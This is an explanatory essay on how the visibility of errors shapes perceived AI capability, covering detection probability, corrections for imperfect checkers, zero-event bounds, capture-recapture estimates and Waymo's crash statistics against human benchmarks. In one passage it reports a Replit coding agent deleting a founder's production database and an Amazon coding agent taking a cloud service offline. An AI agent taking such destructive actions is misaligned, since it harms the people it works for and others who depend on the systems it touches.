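# How the visibility of errors shapes perceived AI capability and the speed of deployment

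## What does it mean to say that text AI seems capable because its mistakes are hard to see?

Some AI mistakes are much easier to see than others. In late September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi made an illegal U-turn in San Bruno, California, in front of police officers on a drink-driving operation. The officers stopped the car but couldn't issue a ticket because it had no driver, so they reported the problem to the company. The police department's Facebook post had more than 500 comments by the time Newsday (2025) ran the story. A chatbot that puts a wrong date in a news summary rarely gets this kind of attention. In early 2025, BBC journalists uncovered errors of this kind by reviewing AI assistants' answers on subjects they knew well. They found that 19% of the answers introduced factual errors, including wrong dates, according to Nieman Lab.

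"Text AI" here means language models and the products that use them, such as chatbots. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents or write code. "Physical AI" means robots, which sense their surroundings and move things in them. It includes driverless cars, whose software reads the road through sensors and does the steering and braking. Text AI can easily look more capable than physical AI, and the hypothesis is that it looks that way partly because people miss more of its mistakes.

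Testing this idea requires distinguishing the errors a system makes from the errors people notice. A system's error rate (e) is the share of its outputs or actions that are wrong, whether or not anyone notices. The detection probability (d) is the chance that someone notices an error and recognises it as the system's. An error is visible if this probability is high in ordinary use and hidden if it is low. The public sees only the observed error rate, which is the share of outputs in which someone notices an error, or roughly e times d. To measure e, an assessor needs ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the system being tested.

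In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used AI models to label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models marked 63% of the conversations as containing some failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. A company that relied on complaints and corrections would have caught only the 12% of failures that were plainly visible. Many of the silent users left the conversation, and some of them had presumably noticed the problem, so the share of failures that went unnoticed is probably below 79%. The finding still matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, because a short list of reported errors is poor evidence of safety if users report few of the errors that occur.

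### What makes an error visible

An AI's mistake is noticed only if someone is looking. On a public road, other people can see what a car does, whether or not its operator wants them to. When a Waymo in Austin turned right into the wrong lane and left a Tesla robotaxi stuck between two Waymos, photographs of the incident appeared on a trade news site (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*). A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who may not check it. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*), though following a link takes about as little time or money as checking can. Sometimes the user has nothing to check. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) gives the example of a spam filter, which silently hides a message and with it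 the evidence of its own mistake.

The person looking must also be able to tell that something is wrong. Most adults know what bad driving looks like. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) says that lay people can often spot errors in the explanations a driverless car gives for its driving, whereas finding errors in a field such as medical diagnosis takes specialist knowledge. It suggests that this ability may amplify the effect of errors on trust, because people also judge the car against their own driving. This suggestion is close to the hypothesis, but it concerns explanations and does not compare cars with chatbots.

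Expertise alone may not be enough to catch errors in AI text. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts assessed a language model's answers to scholarly questions and rarely caught invented citation details. One caught them by chance after noticing errors in their own name. Once the experts had an inventory of error types, several found the invented details. Physical errors also vary in how easy they are to notice. In *Why robots should be technical* (2020), participants watched videos of robots making errors and recognised one error, labelled "No Object", significantly more often than the others.

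Some errors also take longer to notice than others. The officers in San Bruno saw the U-turn as it happened, but an out-of-date answer can go unnoticed for months, and is harder to catch because it used to be right. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) with 22 public broadcasters and other media organisations in 18 countries, found that ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope several months after his death, a case recounted in The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers at the British charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. They found many reliable answers, but also cases where a chatbot presented outdated information as current. Few ordinary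 users would check answers this way. A detection probability therefore means little unless it specifies a period, since an error unlikely to be discovered today may be almost certain to surface within a year.

Finally, people have to trace the error to the system. In San Bruno, people knew whose car it was. With an AI news summary, they can blame the news source instead. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports a BBC finding that people of all ages held the news source cited in an AI summary at least partly responsible for any errors. A reader who spots the wrong date may therefore think less of the newspaper but keep much the same opinion of the chatbot.

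### Visibility is separate from cost and recoverability

Error cost (L) is the loss an error causes, whoever bears it. An error is recoverable if someone can correct it before it does lasting harm. Cost and recoverability are easy to confuse with visibility because the errors that make the news tend to be visible and hard to undo, and to cause large losses.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 documented incidents involving AI agents, systems that take actions towards a user's goals. It examines what people could know, see, stop and undo when something failed. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a company founder's production database and then reported what it had done. The error was easy to see, but the founder learned of it only after the deletion was complete. In another case an Amazon coding agent took a cloud service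 in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, and the people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent. Both agents are text AI, so text AI's mistakes are not always minor.

The one link between these properties is that a hidden error is recoverable only if someone finds it in time. A wrong date, for example, takes seconds to correct once someone knows about it.

Crossing visibility with cost gives four combinations:

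| | Cheap error | Costly error |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible error** | AI-written code fails a software test, and the programmer asks for another version | A driverless car crashes |
| **Hidden error** | A summary contains a small slip, such as a wrong date, that no reader checks | A clinical note records the wrong dose, and no one compares it with what the doctor said |

The top-left and bottom-right cells of this table are more useful for learning about visibility than the familiar comparison between chatbots and cars. Those two examples, in the bottom-left and top-right cells, differ in how serious their errors are as well as in how visible they are.

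Code is text, but its errors are often easy to see. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, which they attributed to the work being easy to verify and users knowing enough to object. By contrast, Brady (2026) reported in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that mistakes by AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the records, can be hard to detect and can lead to medical errors. In England, the patient watchdog Healthwatch found scribes getting the names of drugs and diagnoses wrong in health service records, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

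### The "AI Mismatches" matrices

Designers also have reasons to care how easily people can find errors. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for judging an AI product idea before anyone develops it. The framework draws on 774 cases: 261 cases of harm, 449 industry case studies and about 64 widely used applications. It consists of seven three-by-three grids with the risky areas marked in colour. A team places its idea on each grid and discusses what it finds.

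The "Expectation of Errors" matrix plots how often users expect the system to err against how much error they or the task can tolerate. People who use creative tools, for example, expect plenty of errors and may even find them helpful. A separate matrix, "Error Detection & Mitigation", plots how easy errors are to detect against the effort needed to deal with them. An error is easy to detect if people can notice it without specialist knowledge, like a spelling mistake in a word processor, and hard to detect if finding it takes expertise, investigation or time, like miscounted steps on a fitness tracker. Using ChatGPT to draft legal motions falls in a high-risk region of this matrix, because fake citations are difficult to spot and a lawyer who checks every one loses the time the tool saved.

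Severity has its own grid, "Cost of Errors", which plots the consequences of a mistake against the system's expected performance. Its extremes are a high-speed crash and an unwanted Spotify song that the listener skips. Teams also use the detection matrix to help judge how severe the consequences could be, because even rare errors may do more harm if they are hard to find. Considering severity and detection together is sensible for a design team, but it is safer to keep them separate when working out why one technology looks better than another.

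The frequency axis records how often users *expect* errors, which may be quite different from the actual error rate. If the hypothesis is right, users of a chatbot with many hidden errors will come to expect few, and a team that relies on those expectations will place its idea in the wrong square. Saxena and colleagues also note that people who expect near-perfection may treat a mild error as a catastrophe, which could make them judge cars harshly however visible the cars' mistakes are. The matrices are a tool for discussion and do not test either effect or show how quickly products reach the market.

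### Three claims, and what would test them

The hypothesis is really three claims:

1. Hidden errors raise people's estimate of a system's ability.
2. Hidden errors speed a system's deployment, that is, how soon and how widely people put it to real use outside testing.
3. The apparent lead of text AI over physical AI is therefore partly an illusion.

The claim about people's estimates is the easiest to test. An experimenter can hold the error rate fixed, vary how many errors participants see, and ask how good they think the system is. The claim gains support if estimates rise when fewer errors are visible, and loses it if estimates barely change or if people mark the system down for errors they suspect but cannot see, as someone who has read about chatbots inventing facts might. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment of roughly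 this kind. The researchers predicted, before collecting data, that people who saw more errors would use AI less, and that errors on easy tasks would reduce use more than errors on hard ones. Use is an imperfect measure of estimated ability, since people may use a tool they think mediocre if it is cheap and quick.

Deployment is harder to study, because nobody can randomly assign products to have hidden or visible errors. The claim would be supported if, among products whose errors do about the same harm, those with hidden errors spread sooner and further. It would be weakened if products with less harmful errors were deployed quickly even when everyone could see the errors, as with code that fails its tests, or if more harmful errors held products back even when hidden. AI scribes seem to support the claim, since Stanciuc reports that 27 are in use and none is regulated as a medical device.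 But scribes may have spread because they save doctors time, and one type of product is not enough to test the claim.

Waymo's recent troubles are no more decisive. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California barred Waymo's taxis from freeways in November 2026 after a string of incidents, including one in which a taxi tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock, and that the company then suspended freeway rides nationwide. The errors were conspicuous, but they were also dangerous, and regulators might have acted just as firmly if only an audit had revealed them.

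The claim that text AI's apparent lead over physical AI is an illusion depends on two others: that the visibility of errors affects people's estimates of capability, and that text AI's errors are harder to detect. It could be true even if visibility had no effect on deployment. A gap that narrowed when assessors checked both kinds of system against ground truth and counted every error would support the claim. It would be weaker if text AI looked just as far ahead in work where errors show up quickly, such as software. Assessors would also have to specify whether they mean a gap in capability or in reliability, since text AI could lead on one and trail on the other. Capability is what a system can do under test, often measured by average success, while reliability is how consistently it succeeds over many uses, including rare and difficult ones.

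Text AI can make real progress even when its errors are hard to see. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the old prompts to four newer models and found that the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, though the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible by their definition. The word "partly" in the third claim is therefore important, and how much of text AI's apparent capability comes from hidden errors is an open question.

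Online discussions usually attribute slow progress in self-driving to how serious mistakes on the road are, and hardly mention how visible they are. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a car has to match people's worst-case performance, while most AI tests reward a good average. *Reliability is way more important than people realized*, a forum thread, makes a similar argument. Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* also distinguishes driving from language models by the lives at stake.

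The argument that a chatbot's errors do less harm than a self-driving car's is strong, but a common version of it depends on users noticing the errors. In that version, a bad answer does little harm because the user can ask again, whereas a car in traffic cannot try again. Someone who does not notice a wrong date will not ask again, and the harm then depends on how the date is used.

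## How do missed errors change a measured error rate?

Missed errors make a system look more accurate than it is. If people miss more of one system's errors than another's, the worse system can come out ahead. An error enters the count only if the system makes it (probability e) and someone then notices it (probability d), so:

observed error rate = e × d

Suppose system A gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong and people notice 10% of its errors, while system B gets 10 of 1,000 wrong and people notice 95% of them. On average, people will notice 5 errors from A and 9.5 from B. System A will look nearly twice as reliable even though it makes five times as many errors, because people are 9.5 times as likely to notice an error from B.

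These figures are invented, but the effect can be as large in practice. A company that counted only the plainly visible failures in Potts and Sudhof's ChatGPT conversations would have measured a failure rate of about 7.6% instead of 63%.

Anyone who knows d can recover the true rate by dividing the observed rate by it. Tax authorities face this problem because auditors don't find all the evasion. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, studied US audits from 1982 and 1985. A tax return with no recorded evasion may be honest, or the examiner may have missed something, so:

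P(clean record) = P(no evasion) + P(evasion) × P(examiner misses it)

Feinstein estimated tax evasion and detection together and found that the average examiner detected about half of the evasion. For 1985, each dollar that examiners found corresponded to about $1.96 of evasion. Differences in detection rates between examiners explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers did. Feinstein had already published on the general approach in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990), and the same reasoning applies to unreported road crashes. The 50% figure is uncertain because a low count can mean either little evasion or poor detection, and the data may not distinguish the two.

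### False alarms and silent checks

Feinstein's model assumes that examiners never allege evasion where there is none. People checking AI outputs do sometimes reject correct ones, and so do the language models that developers now use as automatic judges. If f is the share of correct outputs that a checker wrongly flags, then:

share flagged = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If 5% of the answers are wrong, this judge flags 13% of them, mostly false alarms. If half are wrong, it flags only 40%. An imperfect judge can therefore make a good system look worse and a bad one look better. Lee and colleagues use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which in the terms used here is:

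e = (share flagged − f) ÷ (d − f)

For the 13% case this gives (0.13 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10), or 5%, which is the true rate. The values of d and f have to come from a sample that people have also labelled, and they may differ between systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting two models' error rates with the same values can reverse their ranking if the judge is more accurate on one of them.

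No correction can recover the true error rate from a check that never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic judge passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human review confirmed 23 defects. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. The developers had not connected its pass-or-fail result to these notes or to its quality scores. So d can be low because a check doesn't report the errors it detects, as well as because it fails to detect them.

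A measured error rate also depends on the standard of review. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI medical scribes, reports that the share of notes flagged rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. A stricter standard may catch more errors, raise more false alarms or count smaller faults as errors. A published error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the outputs were checked.

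### What zero observed errors can show

Sometimes a test turns up no errors at all. That doesn't mean the error rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. If each output has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of no errors in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) took the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and used it to caution surgeons who reported no complications. It looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood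 vessel. The upper bound on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

The rule assumes that the surgeon would notice the event, which is reasonable for a death. For errors that people can miss, the chance of *seeing* none is (1 − e × d)ⁿ. The bound of 3/n then applies to e × d, and dividing by d gives:

upper bound on e ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

If no errors are observed in 10,000 outputs, the upper bound on the true error rate, e, is 0.03% when checking catches every error (d = 1), but 0.15% when it catches only a fifth of them (d = 0.2). Checking 2,000 outputs perfectly and finding no errors would give the same 0.15% bound. If d is unknown, finding no errors sets no useful limit on e, so a safety case that cites such a result needs a figure for d as well as for the number of outputs, n.

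For very rare harms, more testing soon becomes impractical. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the zero-events calculation to safety tests in which people try to make a model produce harmful output. About 300 clean tests rule out a 1% harm rate with 95% confidence. But for a harm that occurs less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 tests, even 100,000 clean results would not double the odds that the true rate is half as high. Kaur argues that testers then need more sensitive detection. In the formula above, however, raising d from 0.2 to perfect detection helps only as much as running five times as many tests. Kaur finds larger gains from attacks that are much more likely to draw harmful output from an unsafe model than from a safe one.

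The rule also requires that test outputs resemble those in real use and that the number of tests be fixed in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) relaxes the requirement for a fixed number of tests. Its method puts an upper bound on the chance of meeting a failure that testers have not yet seen, and they can stop once the bound is low enough. The method also has a version for imperfect judges.

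It is safer to report the bound for several values of d than for only the lowest plausible one, because readers can then see how much the bound depends on d. Using only the lowest value also combines one pessimistic bound with another, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this produces a result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level.

### Planting known errors

One way to estimate d is to plant errors and count how many a checker catches. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with suggesting this for computer programs. In an example based on the report's figures, a tester plants 20 errors in a program that already has 80. A programmer who doesn't know which errors were planted finds 25, including 6 of the planted ones. The estimate of d is therefore 6/20, or 30%, and the other 19 errors found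 imply that the program originally had about 63 (19 ÷ 0.3).

The true number is 80, and the estimate is off because the counts are small. If 5 of the 25 errors had been planted, the estimate would have been 80, and with 4 it would have been 105.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems combined caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. For instance, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. To notice an omission like this, a reader has to know what the paper should have included.

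The result depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. Litvak had to discard an initial set of errors because the models detected them too easily. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which used papers in astrophysics and machine learning, almost every system caught a larger share of blatant errors than of subtle ones. The mix of errors in real papers is unknown, so 71% may be well above or below the share of genuine errors that the best system would catch.

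Litvak considers correcting for missed errors separately for each type. If reviewers catch only 10% of some type, one could estimate the true number by multiplying the number they find by ten. But this fails for types that nobody catches, because it would mean dividing by a catch rate of zero.

People may also check more carefully when they know that something is wrong, and so may AI systems. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) reports a small pilot in which ChatGPT was given five sets of chemistry results, each with one planted fault. It caught three of the faults when asked for a routine evaluation, and the other two after the user said that a teaching assistant had found something wrong. A d measured when the checker suspects an error may therefore be too high for ordinary use. The pilot also included a case with no planted fault, a simple way to look for the false alarms that planted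 errors cannot reveal.

### Comparing two reviewers

Another method needs no planted errors. Two people review the same material separately, and the overlap between their lists shows how much they are missing. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 6 of the second reviewer's 15, or 40%. If the reviewers work independently, the first reviewer probably found about 40% of all the errors too, so the total is about 50:

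estimated total = (20 × 15) ÷ 6 = 50

Together they found 29 different errors (20 + 15 − 6), which leaves 21 that both missed.

Ecologists use this calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then see how many of them turn up in a second catch. The formula is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes its use in software inspection, where each inspector's list serves as a catch. Chapman's estimator, a common adjustment for small samples, gives 47 in this example.

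The estimate is too low when reviewers tend to miss the same things. Suppose a document has 100 errors, half easy and half hard, and each of two reviewers catches 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each finds 50. If all the errors were equally easy to find, the two lists would share about 25. Instead they share 34, made up of 32 easy errors (50 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 2 hard ones (50 × 0.2 × 0.2). The estimated total is 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74. The reviewers have found 66 errors between them, so the estimated number of missed errors is about 8, when they actually missed 34.

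In general, if N is the true total and the reviewers' detection rates are d₁ and d₂, they will find about N × d₁ and N × d₂ errors. With a share c of all errors on both lists, the formula gives:

estimated total = N × (d₁ × d₂) ÷ c

If the reviewers are independent, c equals d₁ × d₂ and the estimate is right. Shared blind spots make c larger, so the estimate is too low. Briand and colleagues found that estimates from real inspections of requirements documents tended to be too low, and that they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. They recommended a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

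The estimate can also be too high. The 1977 report points out that two programmers with different techniques may find different errors, which makes the overlap between their findings too small. The estimate also rises when two descriptions of the same error are counted as separate errors. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that ecologists overcount animals in this way when a genetic test wrongly identifies a known animal as new.

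A large overlap is therefore ambiguous. When two people independently labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common. The formula estimates a total of about 17 defective conversations, only one more than the 16 they had flagged between them. The two may have found nearly all the defects, or both may have missed the same subtle ones.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method by estimating how many actions by AI agents were missing from logs, in a setting where the true count was available. Using two logs that lost records in the same outages, the method gave a 95% interval containing the true count in 10 of 277 runs. Comparing the logs with a different kind of record, the final state of the system that the agents had changed, raised this to 269 of 277. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs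 because of technical problems, and counting those as failures gives 269 of 300.

This favours reviewing AI outputs with two checkers that work in different ways, such as an expert reader and a test against original records, rather than two people with the same checklist or two language models that make similar mistakes. Theodoro also found that the estimate can fail without warning. In one simulation, raising losses by a fifth on actions that the final state could not show cut the share of successful intervals to 19%, but the intervals barely widened.

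### How engineers account for detection

Engineers have long rated detection separately from occurrence. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each for severity, occurrence and detection, traditionally from 1 to 10. A high detection rating means that existing checks would probably miss the problem, so the rating rises as d falls. The traditional method multiplies the three ratings into a risk priority number. A failure rated 5 for severity and 4 for occurrence scores 40 if its detection rating is 2, but 180 if it is 9. These numbers help a team decide what to fix first, but they are not probabilities.

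IEC 61508, an international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, uses actual failure rates. It classes a failure as dangerous if it could put a safety system in a dangerous state or stop it doing its job, as Iddir (2015) explains. One of the examples in exida's *Back to Basics* is a valve that sticks open when its job is to close in an emergency. The standard then asks what fraction of dangerous failures the system's automatic tests detect. This is the diagnostic coverage (DC), and Schneider Electric's glossary entry *diagnostic coverage* gives the formula for the rest:

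dangerous undetected failures = dangerous failures × (1 − DC)

If a device has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours and its tests detect 90% of them, the tests miss 10. Raising the detection rate to 99% reduces the number missed to 1, even if the device fails just as often.

Diagnostic coverage corresponds to d, but the formula counts the errors that remain hidden, e × (1 − d), whereas an observed error rate counts the errors people notice. System A averages 45 hidden errors per 1,000 outputs, and system B averages 0.5. By this measure A is 90 times worse, although it looked nearly twice as reliable when people counted only the errors they noticed.

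## How do errors come to light in driving and robotics?

The illegal U-turn in San Bruno came to light because police officers happened to be watching. An error like this doesn't appear in the only national database of driverless-car crashes in the United States, because the car hit nothing. Other driving errors are detected through the car's sensors, the crash reports that companies must file, police and insurance records, or the people who step in when the software has trouble. Each channel has its own detection probability, d, so a published crash rate is also an observed error rate.

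### Sensors and mandatory crash reports

A driverless car constantly films and measures its surroundings, so it can record knocks that a human driver might ignore. Waymo estimates from its sensor data that in 41% of the collisions it reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Such a bump usually leaves a dent or a scratch.

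Sensors detect impacts more reliably than mistakes. A car that misreads a road sign drives on as if it had read it correctly, and its log may show nothing unusual. Engineers would find the error only by comparing the recording with the actual sign.

The data also have to reach the company. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. A letter about it from Senator Markey's office points out that a severe crash can destroy the car's data link, so Tesla's automated reporting receives nothing. This has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Other people will notice a fatal crash, but a safety statistic based only on automated reports could leave out some of the most serious errors.

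US companies have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, since 2021. Before that, the agency heard about them haphazardly, for instance from the press or local police, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A driverless-car company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It has until the middle of the following month to report other crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage. It must also report crashes with less damage by then, but only if the driverless car was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

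The order makes it hard for a company to overlook a crash. The company must report a crash it learns of from a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the allegation. A driverless car can also count as involved without touching anything, if someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed to a collision between other vehicles. Failing to report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

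So d is probably high for crashes that cause injury or serious damage. It is lower for minor collisions, because the 2025 version of the order stopped requiring reports of many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary driverless car. The consumer group Consumer Reports criticised that version for cutting some reporting requirements and for doing too little about underreporting. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) responds to similar concerns. The agency says it checks company reports against police reports, press coverage and consumer complaints, but it declined to require independent verification. It also declined to require reports of near misses, because they would add to companies' paperwork.

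From June to December 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and 787 involving systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. By July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up on reports filed under the new version of its crash-reporting order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the 517 crashes alone, because the order doesn't require companies to report how far the cars drove. The rate would be about 52 crashes per million miles if the cars drove 10 million miles in total, but about 0.5 if they drove a billion. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects and says it isn't designed for comparing technologies. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and other companies do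 not, so researchers can calculate a meaningful rate only for Waymo.

### Police and insurance records

Crashes are much more likely to go unreported when a person is driving than when a car drives itself. Drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds about $1,000, and many don't report even those crashes, often to avoid higher insurance premiums. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation.

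Waymo uses an estimate from a 2023 NHTSA report by Blincoe and colleagues that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. For crashes that only damage property, Waymo's website attributes two figures to the same report, 60% and 69.7%. The second may be a misprint for 59.7%, which would round to 60%. On these estimates, police records include about 68% of human drivers' injury crashes (d = 0.68) but only 30% to 40% of their property-damage crashes (d = 0.3 to 0.4).

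Driverless cars look worse than they are because companies report many crashes that human drivers would probably not report to the police. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, all on public roads with the automation engaged. They judged that a reasonable person would probably have told the police about 22% of them. Comparing all 736 with police records of human crashes would therefore make driverless cars look more than four times as crash-prone as a like-for-like count would.

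Insurance claims can reveal crashes that the police never hear about, if someone files a claim. They miss damage that people settle privately and bad driving that harms nobody. Waymo reports that a study of claims over 25 million miles driven by its cars found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so having newer cars explains little of the difference.

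### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its website compares the crashes in those miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places. Rates are per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Correction for unreported human crashes |
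|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | None |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | None |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 32% |

These crash rates don't measure how often Waymo's cars make errors. Waymo counts every crash of these kinds in which its car made contact with something while driving, including crashes that other drivers caused. The table leaves out Waymo errors that ended without contact.

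Waymo's serious-injury rate is based on very few crashes. Waymo says it had 55 fewer of these crashes than the benchmark predicts, which implies about 3, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. If 3 is the right count, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, but all of it is far below the human benchmark of 0.21. Waymo has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately.

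Waymo classifies an injury as serious based on the police report, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. There are so few recorded serious crashes that three more among the unknown cases would double the rate, though it would still be about a tenth of the benchmark.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. The benchmark varies greatly by location. For injury crashes, it is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

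The next step corrects for injury crashes that never reached the police by dividing the police-reported rate by d, the share of injury crashes that are reported. With d at 0.68, the corrected human benchmark of 3.77 implies an uncorrected rate of about 2.56. Without the correction, Waymo's injury-crash rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower, so most of the gap does not depend on it.

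Waymo also has to use the same measure for its robotaxis and for human drivers, so it counts crashed vehicles for both. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and hits someone else's car has done no worse than either of them. But if an analyst counts crashes for the humans and crashed vehicles for the robotaxi, the robotaxi will look twice as dangerous. This mistake is easy to make with published totals, because in 2022 the US had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

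The human benchmark relies on police records, which don't list vehicles that made no contact, so Waymo also excludes crashes in which its car made no contact. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash may appear in NHTSA's database but won't appear in Waymo's comparison.

The comparison has other limits. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. None of its five areas gets much snow. The national figure of 32% may be wrong for particular cities. The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a lower crash rate can show that Waymo is safer than existing traffic, but not necessarily safer than a sober, attentive driver. The comparison also excludes freeways.

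One of the limits probably makes Waymo look worse in the comparison than it should. The human figures for serious-injury and airbag crashes include only crashes reported to the police, since Waymo found no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported. The true human rates are therefore likely to be higher than the table shows.

### Independent checks

Waymo produced this analysis itself, but it used methods from peer-reviewed papers and published its mileage and a list of crashes so that others could repeat the work. Quartz reports that critics have asked for more independent evaluation.

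In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each driverless crash and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted a crash as reportable if an airbag had inflated, but not if someone had complained of pain and then left the scene. Over about 50 million driverless miles, 64 of Waymo's crashes met the standard, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate of running into the back of another vehicle was 91% lower, and its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower.

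The result varied by city. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The result also depends on which crashes are counted. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while the 35% from IIHS covers all crashes serious enough to report, including those that only damaged property. For injury crashes across all the cities, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

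This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers on the streets where they operate. The two analyses are not fully independent, because both rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. But IIHS compared the Waymo crashes that a person should report with the crashes that people did report, which if anything makes human drivers look better than they are. IIHS's method requires reading every account by hand, which Teoh and colleagues call unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

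### Errors that cause no crash

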